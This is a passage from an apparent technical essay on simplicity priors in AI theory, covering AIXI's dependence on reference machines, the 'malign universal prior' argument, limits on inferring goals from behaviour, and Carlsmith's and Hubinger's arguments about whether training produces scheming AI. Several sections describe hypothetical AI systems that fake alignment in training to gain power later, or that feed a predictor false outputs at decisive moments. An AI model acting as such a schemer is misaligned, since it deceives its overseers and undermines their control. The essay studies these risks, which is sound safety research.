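Thompson sampling has a stronger guarantee if the environment allows recovery from mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that switches to the best policy after any series of mistakes regains nearly all the achievable value, with a loss that shrinks over time. In such an environment, with suitable discounting, the average reward per step that Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy goes to zero. Recoverability is a very strong assumption when the discount factor is constant, because the agent's horizon doesn't grow and recovery would have to become faster and faster.

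Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. Leike describes a choice among many arms, where the first arm gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown arm gives exactly 1, and the others give nothing. With about 1,000 arms, a horizon of 1,000 steps, and a reward of 0.9995 from the first arm, a Bayesian agent stays with the first arm and loses about 0.5 in total. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

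All these guarantees are asymptotic, so an agent can waste any finite number of steps and still satisfy them. Leike sees no way to prove useful rates of convergence without further assumptions about the environment.

Leike and Hutter instead treat AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence. Given a reference machine, AIXI describes the best way to act on the assumptions built into that machine, but it doesn't justify those assumptions. This seems the most defensible reply. An agent sometimes needs firm beliefs about actions it has never tried. The belief that walking off a cliff leads to permanently low reward has the same form as a dogma, and an agent that tested it would regret it. Neither the invariance theorem nor the agent's experience can distinguish sensible fears from unfounded ones before the agent takes the risk, so whoever chooses the machine is partly choosing which risks the agent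 avoids.

### Agents that belong to their own world

Recent work has changed other parts of AIXI but kept the universal prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with more general utility functions. The agent still maximises an expectation under a universal mixture, so its choices depend on the reference machine.

Several other papers enlarge the set of hypotheses. AIXI's prior covers only computable environments, and AIXI is uncomputable, so the prior gives no weight to an environment that contains another AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses this with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. An agent with such an oracle can include other agents of its own kind in its hypotheses.

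*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent as part of the world it predicts. Its agents use a single mixture over "universes", each of which describes the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter independently proposed a similar agent, Joint AIXI. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Joint AIXI's own behaviour lies outside the set of hypotheses it considers, and it fails to learn from some uncomputable histories. A different reference machine wouldn't help, because it would only reweight the existing hypotheses, not add the missing ones.

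Including the agent in its own model doesn't remove the dogmatic prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment with several agents, and any deterministic policies for them, each agent can hold beliefs that make its policy optimal and that its observations never contradict. For example, each agent can believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic.

Under the universal prior, an agent's policy and its environment are not independent, because a universe in which they share code has a shorter description. The strength of this dependence, in bits, is roughly the description length of the policy plus that of the environment, minus that of the two together. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that it can be arbitrarily large on every reference machine.

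The strength of the link in a particular case still depends on the machine. Suppose an agent with a 10,000-bit description meets a copy of itself in an otherwise simple world. Describing the two separately takes about 20,000 bits, but describing them together takes little more than 10,000, so the link is nearly 10,000 bits. If a change of machine alters each of the three description lengths by at most 500 bits, it alters the link by at most 1,500, apart from a normalising constant, so most of the link remains. For an agent with a 300-bit description, the same change could erase it.

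The choice of reference machine can determine whether two agents cooperate. In one example, two identical agents that care only about the next reward play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each gives some prior weight to the hypothesis that the other's action always matches its own. With the payoffs in the example, the agents end up cooperating if this hypothesis starts with more weight than all the hypotheses on which the other player defects forever, and defecting if it starts with less. Under a universal prior, these weights depend on description lengths, so when the weights are close, a translation overhead of a few bits can turn lasting cooperation into lasting defection.

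## The argument that the universal prior favours hypotheses containing agents

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could mislead its users even on an ordinary machine, not just on machines designed to make AIXI fail, like those in the previous section. Some short programs describe whole universes, and agents may evolve in some of those universes. Those agents might work out that someone elsewhere bases decisions on the universal prior, and then arrange their own universe's output to influence that person's predictions.

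Critics call such a prior "malign". The LessWrong discussion forum's page *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts about the argument, dated 2018 to 2025. The debate relies on rough estimates of description length, and a difference of a few hundred bits can reverse the conclusion.

### A detour through another universe

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, considers programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. A second simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from its beginning; both output what the person types. A fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the simulated person types.

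The universal prior weights a program by its length, regardless of its running time. Simulating the whole universe may take a shorter program than simulating the Earth alone, because the early universe is easier to describe than the present state of the Earth. For the same reason, a program that takes a detour through simulating another universe could be the shortest of all if that universe is simple enough.

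Xu shows how a detour can shorten a program by imagining a language, python^10, in which programmers have to type every letter of an instruction ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with exec. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, these programs would bypass it.

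In Christiano's argument, the detour works as follows.

1. The program specifies a simple universe and runs it until agents evolve and spread. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a fixed rule.

2. The program reads its output from some place in that universe, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals.

3. The agents discover that their universe has a short program, so its output has a large weight in the universal prior. They guess which places are simplest to read from and take control of them.

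4. They simulate other universes, find someone who is about to base an important decision on the prior, and copy that user's observations into the output.

5. The output matches the user's data, so the program keeps its weight as the evidence accumulates. At the important moment, the agents output a false continuation that leads to the decision they want.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the first program contains no instruction to cheat. The agents' plan to cheat follows from the laws and starting state of their universe.

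### What it costs to specify a location

A program that simulates a universe also has to specify which part of it produces the data. If there are 2^n possible places and none is special, specifying one takes n bits, because Kraft's inequality limits their total weight to 1 and an equal weight of 2^(−n) corresponds to an n-bit codeword. A few special places, such as the centre of the starting pattern, can have shorter codewords, but at most 2^k places can have codewords of k bits or fewer.

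Suppose the user's universe has 10^24 planets. Picking one takes about 80 bits. Picking one second since the Big Bang takes another 59, and picking one square metre of the Earth's surface takes 49, so the total is about 190 bits.

The direct program also needs a bridge rule, which converts physical events at that place, such as voltages in a camera, into the bits that the predictor receives. Vanessa Kosoy argued in a review of Xu's post that the agents gain an advantage here because they can learn the data format by studying their simulation, which takes them time but does not lengthen the program. They then write the finished bits in a place that is easy to read.

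The agents still have to choose whom to influence. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) describes first rejecting the argument because the agents also have to specify the user's planet. Wyeth now accepts that the agents' aim of influencing decisions already supplies most of this information. Agents with that aim would never simulate the view from inside a star or a dust cloud, whereas a direct program has to rule out such places. If the user's universe contains a quadrillion predictions worth influencing, choosing one takes about 50 bits instead of 190.

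All the locations in a universe share a total weight of 1, so running more copies of a simulation adds weight only if the copies occupy more of the locations that are easy to specify. Extra copies therefore help less than they seem to in a passage by Wei Dai that Wyeth quotes. It suggests that one civilisation could run a trillion simulations of the user's world, each with about as much weight as the original, giving them a combined lead of 40 bits.

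### Comparing the two totals

Xu estimates that the agents' universe takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to describe. This is rounded up from 14 bytes: four for the rules of the Game of Life, eight for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid, and two for reading the output. The first two rows of the table add up to a similar total. The other figures in the table are invented, except for the 190 bits worked out above.

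| What the program has to specify | Direct hypothesis, bits | Hypothesis with agents, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the agents' universe | 0 | 110 |
| Where and how to read that universe's output | 0 | 20 |
| A history in which the agents try this and guess the output location | 0 | 30 |
| Laws and starting state of the user's universe | 400 | 400 |
| Which observer's data to output | 190 | 50 |
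| Bridge rule | 200 | 0 |
| **Total** | **790** | **610** |

The third row assumes that one civilisation in a thousand tries to influence the prior (10 bits) and that one in a million of those guesses the right location (20 bits). The user's universe appears in both columns because the agents have to pick it out from all the universes they could simulate. Unpredictable details in the data, such as camera noise, would add the same number of bits to both totals.

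On these figures, the hypothesis with agents is 180 bits shorter and has about 10^54 times the weight. But the two hypotheses would be equal in length if the first two rows added up to 310 bits instead of 130. Xu gives a range of 80 to 8,000 bits (10 to 1,000 bytes) for those rows. The hypothesis with agents is 230 bits shorter at the low end of that range and 7,690 bits longer at the high end.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. Xu bases it on a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, both of which are far simpler than intelligent life.

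Xu also compares the description length of the agents' universe with the size of the observations that a user would feed into the prior before an important decision, which is at least a megabyte. The universe's description is short compared with the data, but the direct hypothesis accounts for the same data and may also be short. The comparison would matter if specifying the user directly also took about a megabyte, because agents who saved only 1% of that would gain 80,000 bits, ten times the top of Xu's range.

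### Changing the machine

If the lead is only 180 bits, a change of reference machine can reverse it. Tromp's translations between lambda terms and combinators take up to 130 bits in one direction and 617 in the other. Even if each of the two totals changed by at most 130 bits, the lead could change by 260.

Xu's sources show how much the choice of programming language matters. Programmers have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu uses the shortest version and counts it as only about four bytes of information. If Xu had instead counted one of the longer versions at its full length, with nothing else in the table changed, the agents would trail by 44, 100 or 556 bits, respectively.

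Xu defends using the shortest version by arguing that the agents can reason about the machine too. They can ignore users whose machines make the agents' universe hard to describe. If between one in a million and one in a billion users have a suitable machine, this saves the agents 20 to 30 bits in choosing a user. Participants in the debate call this saving the anthropic update.

However, reasoning about a machine doesn't shorten any program on it. A user whose machine needs 96 bytes for the Game of Life is a poor target for agents who live in that universe, however clever they are. That user might still be vulnerable to agents in another universe that has a short program on the same machine. Xu stresses that the argument needs only one such universe. It is plausible that one exists for small, ordinary languages, since many simple rules allow rich computation, but nobody has proved this for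 any particular machine.

The argument therefore depends on the choice of machine. On a machine built to give the user's data a one-bit program, the direct hypothesis easily outweighs hypotheses containing agents. Other ways of weighting programs allow the same freedom. At most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so any prior over infinitely many programs has to give very long ones little weight. Within any finite range of lengths, it can still rank the programs in any order.

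A program could also apply the anthropic update without relying on agents. It would search simulated universes for important users of the prior and output their data, with no agent trying to mislead them. But it would have to contain a definition of an important decision and an interpreter for the reference machine, which takes up to 232 bits on Tromp's machine. Christiano expects a simple universe to take fewer bits, though that too depends on the machine.

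Xu suggests a defence in which the user picks the machine using very precise historical data. Agents who couldn't simulate that history exactly wouldn't know which machine to target, so they would lose the saving of 20 to 30 bits. They would still be ahead if they led by 180 bits without it.

### How often the agents could cheat

The error bound for Solomonoff's predictor holds even if the argument is right. Suppose the hypothesis with agents is 20 bits ahead when the user makes a decision, so the direct hypothesis has a probability of about one in a million. If the direct hypothesis predicts every later bit correctly, the predictor's total future log-loss is at most about 20 bits. The predictor can therefore give the correct bit a probability of ½ or less at most about 20 times. With a lead of 180 bits, it could do so up to about 180 times.

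That is a small number of mistakes for a system that makes billions of predictions, but one may be enough to cause harm. In Xu's example, the user asks which program to write and run next, and the agents answer with a program that serves their own goals. An agent like AIXI might never discover the error if the false prediction made it avoid the action that would reveal it.

Wyeth points out that the hypothesis must also specify when the agents intervene. The weights of all possible moments add up to at most 1, so the weight left for later moments shrinks towards zero. A user who never sees an intervention should eventually stop expecting one. Wyeth warns that this could take many years, because the description length of a date grows very slowly and important moments are often easy to describe.

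### Simulating the user's world

The agents must know what the user has observed and what the user will do with the prediction. Xu considers the objection that simulating other universes takes too much computing power, and replies that the agents could spread this computing burden over many universes that they want to influence.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raises a more basic problem. The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it, and agents in a computable universe can't simulate someone who does.

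The agents face a different problem if the user relies on a computable approximation, because a close approximation would have to run the agents' own universe among its programs. The agents would then be simulating a user who is simulating them, and each layer would run more slowly than the one outside it. By the time their simulation reached the moment when the user reads their output, that moment would already be in their past.

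A practical approximation would also favour fast programs, so it would give little weight to a program that has to simulate whole galaxies first. nostalgebraist concludes that the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it, and that they have no influence over the practical predictors they can reason about.

One commenter replied by analogy that one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of the government and the nine rival experts. nostalgebraist answered that rough guesses may not be good enough in a system that refers to itself, where a small error can change the outcome completely.

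A simpler reply is that the agents may not need to simulate the prior. If the user's universe is computable until someone first consults the prior, the agents can simulate it up to that point, copy the observations and add the continuation they want. This strategy works against a user who somehow acquires an uncomputable device, but for anyone with an ordinary computer, nostalgebraist's objection seems right.

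### Penalties for running time

A speed prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In the version Xu describes, the penalty for slowness is the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling of the time adds one bit.

The logarithmic penalty on running time also applies to the direct hypothesis, since it too simulates a universe. Suppose the direct program takes 10^100 steps, a penalty of 332 bits, and the program with agents takes 10^130, a penalty of 432 bits. The agents' lead then falls from 180 bits to 80. Their program would have to be about 10^54 times slower than the direct one to lose the whole lead. A program that didn't simulate a universe would have a penalty a few hundred bits smaller, but it might need many thousands more bits to describe the user's surroundings. A logarithmic penalty may therefore leave both kinds of simulated universe ahead of everything else.

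A strict time limit has a much stronger effect. Commenters on Wyeth's post discuss a predictor like Bushnaq's, which stops programs that run too long. One commenter notes that such limits usually exclude our universe and universes full of agents as hypotheses. The predictor then has to rely on fast approximations.

The same commenter worries that one of these approximations could itself be an efficient learner with its own goals. The predictor's error bound would limit total mistakes, but wouldn't stop the learner from saving a false prediction for an important moment. Evan Hubinger gives a related reason, summarised by Xu, for doubting that time penalties are enough. A fast way to classify images might be to search for a neural network and then run it. Finding a fast network can take longer than finding a slow one, so the quickest overall procedure may use a network that is slower than necessary,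 and the extra computation could serve some other purpose. Hubinger's argument shows that time penalties don't rule out such programs, but not that such programs are likely.

### Whether the agents would bother

Even if civilisations would rarely spend resources on influencing strangers in other universes, that rarity adds few bits to the hypothesis. If one civilisation in a million tries, the hypothesis needs 20 bits instead of the 10 in the table. To cancel a lead of 180 bits, the fraction that tries would have to be about 10^54 times smaller than one in a thousand.

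A reason not to manipulate the universal prior would matter much more if it applied to almost every civilisation. Wyeth suspects that caring about influence over other mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake, which advanced agents might all avoid. Xu mentions that nobody gains by manipulating the prior if everyone who understands the argument refuses to use it. This fails if some people use the prior without having thought of the argument.

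Agents with opposing goals might also cancel out each other's influence. But a universe that is ten bits simpler than its nearest rival has 1,024 times the weight, so Xu suggests that one simple universe might have most of the influence on a given machine. Xu also suggests that agents in very few universes might care about any particular decision. If a hundred equally simple universes competed, the agents in each could act with a probability of 1% and accept a hundredth of the expected gain. The penalty for acting that rarely would be fewer than seven bits per universe.

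Wyeth argues that the agents' universe must also meet several other conditions at once, including being simple, offering plenty of computing power, and producing intelligent life early, because a late reading time may be hard to describe. Xu is less worried about late reading times, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice".

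### Predictors that reason instead of simulating

No real learning system can run the programs the argument describes. Xu concedes that the problem may not matter in the real world because the prior is hard to compute, but notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same reasoning to neural networks.

Kosoy thinks the problem is much more general and threatens any powerful system that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained, and can reason about which civilisations are likely to exist. Such a system could infer that it is probably in a simulation and try to satisfy the simulators, without ever simulating their universe.

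Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, restates the argument with an example. Humanity asks a superintelligent predictor whether its president will, in ten years' time, approve of having gone to war with an alien neighbour. The predictor reasons that simulations of such moments take few resources and probably outnumber the real ones. It expects most simulators to have values closer to the aliens' and to reward surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, although humanity would have won the war.

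This version replaces the comparison of description lengths with an estimate of how many simulations exist. Matolcsi notes that in an infinite universe this number is undefined until one chooses how to weight the observers, and the universal prior is one way to do so. With that choice, the estimate again depends on description lengths, and therefore on the choice of machine.

Matolcsi blames the humans in the story for asking only for a probability. A decision matters far more in the real world, where the future of many planets depends on it, than in a short simulation. Someone who wants good results should therefore weight each possibility by its importance as well as its probability. Even if the predictor is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, a decision that matters a million times more in the real world should depend almost entirely on what would happen there.

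## Simplicity as a guide to an agent's goals

The malign-prior argument is about simple hypotheses that contain agents. Simplicity is also used to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, by picking the simplest explanation when several goals would fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work for people, who make systematic mistakes. Their proof relies on a constant overhead.

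### Planners and rewards

The paper represents behaviour as a policy π, which picks one action in each state of the world. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skills and biases. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy π can predict every action but still can't infer what the agent wants. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and output π regardless. So whatever an assistant does to help the agent, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

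A preference for simple hypotheses usually removes this kind of problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that here it leaves three "degenerate" pairs:

- **Indifferent:** the planner outputs π whatever the reward is, and the reward is always 0.
- **Greedy:** the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the action that π picks and 0 for any other.
- **Negated greedy:** the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for the action that π picks and 0 for any other.

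For example, Ann takes an umbrella when it rains, unless she is late, and never takes one in dry weather. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry and forgets the umbrella when she is in a hurry. The degenerate pairs produce the same choices with these rewards for taking and leaving the umbrella:

| Situation | Ann's choice | Indifferent (take / leave) | Greedy (take / leave) | Negated greedy (take / leave) |
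|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, on time | Take | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Rain, late | Leave | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
| Dry, on time | Leave | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
| Dry, late | Leave | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |

An assistant that maximised the indifferent pair's reward would have no reason to do anything. With the greedy pair, it would make sure Ann got wet whenever she was late in the rain. With the negated pair, it would make Ann do the opposite of whatever she does now, so she would carry an umbrella on every dry day.

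### Why the degenerate pairs are short

Let L be the description length of the simplest pair compatible with π. The proof turns this pair into each of the degenerate ones.

1. Start with the L-bit program that outputs the simplest pair.

2. Add fixed instructions that apply its planner to its reward. The result is a program for π.

3. Add fixed instructions that build a degenerate pair from π. For the greedy pair, they define a reward that runs π and checks whether the action matches, and a planner that searches for the highest reward.

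4. The added instructions don't depend on the policy. If the longest set takes c bits, each degenerate pair has a description of at most L + c bits. Each is also compatible with π, so none has a description shorter than L.

A similar argument applies to any planner-reward pair (p, R), including the one people would consider correct. Flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner flip it back gives a pair with the same behaviour and the opposite goal. Doing this twice restores the original pair, so the two description lengths differ by at most a constant.

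Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small in it. They don't calculate c for any language, and they acknowledge that in some contrived language the correct pair has a one-symbol description.

Penalising running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. A greedy planner that checks 16 actions might run the policy 16 times, which adds four bits under a logarithmic penalty. The paper shows how to avoid even these four bits, using a planner that detects this kind of reward and runs the policy once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

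### Whether the intended pair is longer

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair, the one that matches human judgement, is probably much longer than the minimum. They state this as a conjecture because formally defining the intended pair would already solve the problem.

Their main reason is that the intended pair contains detailed information about mistakes. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to specify the size of the mistake for each good. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they treat every action as perfect or every action as the worst possible. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so the policy alone may not determine the intended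 pair. And nobody has found a simple rule for deriving preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

These reasons are much weaker than the proof. A human policy is extremely complex, so the intended pair could be complex and still be the simplest. If a brain computes its actions from something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for its behaviour may do the same. The degenerate pairs would then need that program plus extra instructions.

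The argument also seems to prove too much. Adding a few instructions to the shortest program for all events would give a "law" that lists every event and could replace the laws of physics, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws. But someone who only wants to predict events doesn't care how a program divides them into laws and starting conditions, whereas an assistant has to know which part of a person's behaviour comes from the goal. The disagreement therefore depends on whether brains separate goals from whatever else produces behaviour. If behaviour comes from many interacting habits and drives, the shortest program may have no part that is clearly the reward.

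### What the constant does

The bound of c bits doesn't determine the order of the degenerate pairs, which can change with the reference machine. Suppose that, in addition to the policy, they need these numbers of bits in two invented languages:

| Pair | Language A | Language B, with a short command for finding the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 25 | 40 |
| Greedy | 40 | 20 |
| Negated greedy | 45 | 25 |

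Under the universal prior, the indifferent pair is 32,768 times as probable as the greedy one in language A, while the greedy pair is about a million times as probable as the indifferent one in language B. The choice of language also determines whether the intended pair or its negation is shorter. "Maximise gains" and "minimise losses" are about equally short, yet in this formalism the second can describe an agent that wants to lose money but is bad at it.

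In Solomonoff prediction, a constant overhead matters less as data accumulate. Here its effect never shrinks, because all compatible pairs predict exactly the same actions. A pair that starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 over another keeps those odds however many actions we observe. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records but require different actions. A procedure that uses only the records has the same chance of choosing a given action in both worlds. Its chances of being right in each therefore add up to at most 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time, no matter how many records of the same kind it has.

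However, a constant can also favour the intended pair. If that pair is the simplest and each degenerate pair needs 50 more bits, the prior favours it over each of them by about 10^15 to 1. The proof that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum doesn't rule this out, so the claim that simplicity fails also depends on the conjecture.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Most methods for inferring rewards avoid the problem by fixing the planner. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, under this assumption, behaviour determines the reward up to a "potential" if the observer also knows how actions affect the world and how much the agent discounts the future.

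A potential is any function Φ that gives each state a number. Suppose the reward at every step is changed by adding the discounted expected Φ of the next state and subtracting the Φ of the current state. Over a whole sequence of steps, these changes cancel except for the Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so its behaviour stays the same. This ambiguity about the reward is much milder than confusing a goal with its opposite, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove most of it.

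*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the number of unknown rewards with the number of independent values that behaviour provides. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities of the three actions in each state add up to 1, so behaviour provides only 20 independent values. Ten more restrictions are therefore needed, such as setting the reward of one action in each state to zero. If the agent's beliefs are also unknown, even more assumptions are needed.

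Noisy rationality also describes systematic mistakes poorly. Under this model, we would infer that Ann minds getting wet less when she is late. A less restrictive class of planners might help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies agents that weigh the value of information against the cost of obtaining it. Ann might not check the weather when she is late, because checking takes time. Observing such an agent in several environments gives a set of possible preferences and information costs, not a unique answer.

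Some researchers accept that several rewards will remain possible. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour, but even this can be impossible if the observer sees just one fixed pair of policies. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing whatever performs best under the worst reward still possible. This can't replace assumptions about the planner, because if a reward and its opposite are both possible, every gain under one is a loss under the other, and the most cautious policy achieves nothing under either.

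Another option is to examine the agent's internal algorithm. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and decides to call. She may want to win money, or want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. If she judges her chances from her cards, she expects to win, so calling suggests that she wants money, but if she judges them from Bob's confident manner, she expects to lose, so calling suggests that she wants him to win. Someone could tell from her algorithm which method she uses, but only if they knew what its parts represent, which is itself a hard problem for a human brain.

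If Ann says what she wants, treating her words as an honest report is another assumption about her planner, because a full description of her policy already includes everything she would say. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people make such "normative assumptions" about each other all the time, which would explain why people often agree about what someone wants.

### Simple goals in trained systems

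A similar ambiguity arises in predicting which goal an AI system will acquire in training, because several goals may lead to the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that the outcome then depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For example, a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another relies on colour, although shape would work as well.

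Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers whether training might produce schemers, systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose the trainers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as collecting those coins or getting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal that power would help it achieve, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Training could therefore give a schemer the simplest of many goals. If training favours simple goals, this would be a reason to expect schemers.

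Carlsmith distinguishes two measures of simplicity. One is the length of a program that does what the network does, written in a language such as Python. This length depends on the language, and Carlsmith doubts that one can ignore the constant by which lengths can differ between languages. The other is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the network uses for the task. This count doesn't require choosing a programming language, but it depends on the network's design and on what the network has already learned.

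### The cost of pointing at a goal

A complex goal may need few extra parameters in a system that already represents the relevant concepts. Carlsmith starts with a generous upper bound on how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal than honesty. If a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the network. But a schemer would save fewer than that, because it has to understand honesty in order to fake it. It could save only the parameters that turn the concept into a goal.

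The concepts can be pictured as a numbered list, and a goal as a pointer to one entry. In Carlsmith's example, the goal the trainers specified is entry 12,634, while some goal that leads to scheming is among the first 100. The length of a pointer grows with the logarithm of the entry's number. In binary, 12,634 has 14 digits and the numbers up to 100 have at most seven, so the schemer's pointer is at least seven bits shorter.

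Even with 2^50 concepts, a pointer to one of them needs no more than 50 bits on average. If each bit takes one parameter and the simplest suitable non-scheming goal has a pointer of about average length, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network's parameters. Carlsmith expects the details of this estimate to be tricky, since nobody knows whether networks store goals this way.

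Whether 50 bits matter depends on how training favours simplicity. If each extra bit halved the chance of a goal, as under the universal prior, the simpler goal would be about 10^15 times as likely. Hubinger's analysis assumes roughly this relationship, but Carlsmith doesn't take it for granted. In the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, a simpler goal helps because it frees parameters for other uses. Saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would then make a negligible difference. Carlsmith guesses that schemers lose more from the extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect than they gain from simpler goals.

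A lead of 50 bits is also smaller than most of the translation constants Tromp found, so changing the language could reverse the order of the two goals when program length is the measure.

Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that training selects strongly for simplicity. If it did, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce systems with that goal, which seems implausible. Perhaps concepts that are important in training become easier to turn into goals. But this would also make it easier for the system to acquire the goal the trainers specified.

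### Counting goals

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals instead of their simplicity. According to this argument, training is more likely to produce a schemer because far more goals would lead to scheming than to good performance for other reasons. Carlsmith thinks this neglects how strongly training selects among goals. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for every other suitable goal, and each training step could halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps would overcome the difference. A large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith still gives some weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, in which scheming is worth taking seriously because there are many routes to it. He estimates the overall chance of scheming at about 25% for somewhat better than human-level systems trained with standard methods.

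Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance at perhaps 0.1% or less. They point out that the same reasoning would imply neural networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong about most of the others, yet networks trained this way generalise to new problems. Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a separate goal that training could swap for a simpler one. They see a goal as just a way of describing patterns in behaviour.

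Defenders reply that one should count programs or parameter settings, not functions. Suppose a system has room for 1,000 bits and ignores everything after the end of its program. A 400-bit program can then appear in 2^600 ways, and a 410-bit program in only 2^590. The shorter program can appear in 1,024 times as many ways, and the universal prior favours it by the same factor. This count favours simple functions, so it doesn't predict that networks fail to generalise. In a comment on the essay by Belrose and Pope, Steven Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. A short program could also read its goal from the random bits that follow it, and most such goals would be bad.

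This reply answers the objection about generalisation, but it makes the result depend on how training weights different networks, which nobody understands well. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to a paradox about drawing a random chord in a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks its endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint at random. One commenter argues that goals compatible with human survival would be rare under almost any natural way of counting. The author replies that most possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse might produce no legs, yet evolution produces legs reliably.

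Experiments with weak systems don't settle the question. Another commenter on the essay by Belrose and Pope cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the training data. Byrnes replies that such an agent is far too simple to scheme, and that almost any goal fits the training data for an agent that can scheme, because pretending to share the trainers' goal is the best way to pursue its own.

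Recent work treats simplicity as one influence among several. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares training to Bayesian updating, with rewarded behaviour as the evidence and a prior that depends partly on simplicity, speed and the number of possible goals. Simplicity could favour both schemers and systems that just seek reward, because either kind of goal works in every situation. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training could settle on a simpler, misaligned solution even when the data fully specify the right behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judges the chance of training producing undesirable long-term goals in this way to be "very unlikely to plausible", depending on a model's inductive biases and how people use it.

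## Description length of trained neural networks

Carlsmith could only guess how many parameters a simpler goal would save, because nobody knows how networks store goals. The description length of a whole network is easier to study, and researchers have estimated it for networks with up to about a billion parameters. Their figures for the same data differ by factors of thousands, depending on which code they use.

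### Two-part and prequential codes

Suppose Alice and Bob both have 60,000 images of handwritten digits, but only Alice has the labels, which identify the digit in each image. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same network, and it assigns probability p to a label, she can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label takes 3.32 bits if all ten digits are equally probable, but only 0.014 bits if the network assigns it a probability of 0.99.

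But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained network. With a two-part code, Alice first sends the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and then sends the labels with the network's help. The total is

L(θ) − log Q(labels),

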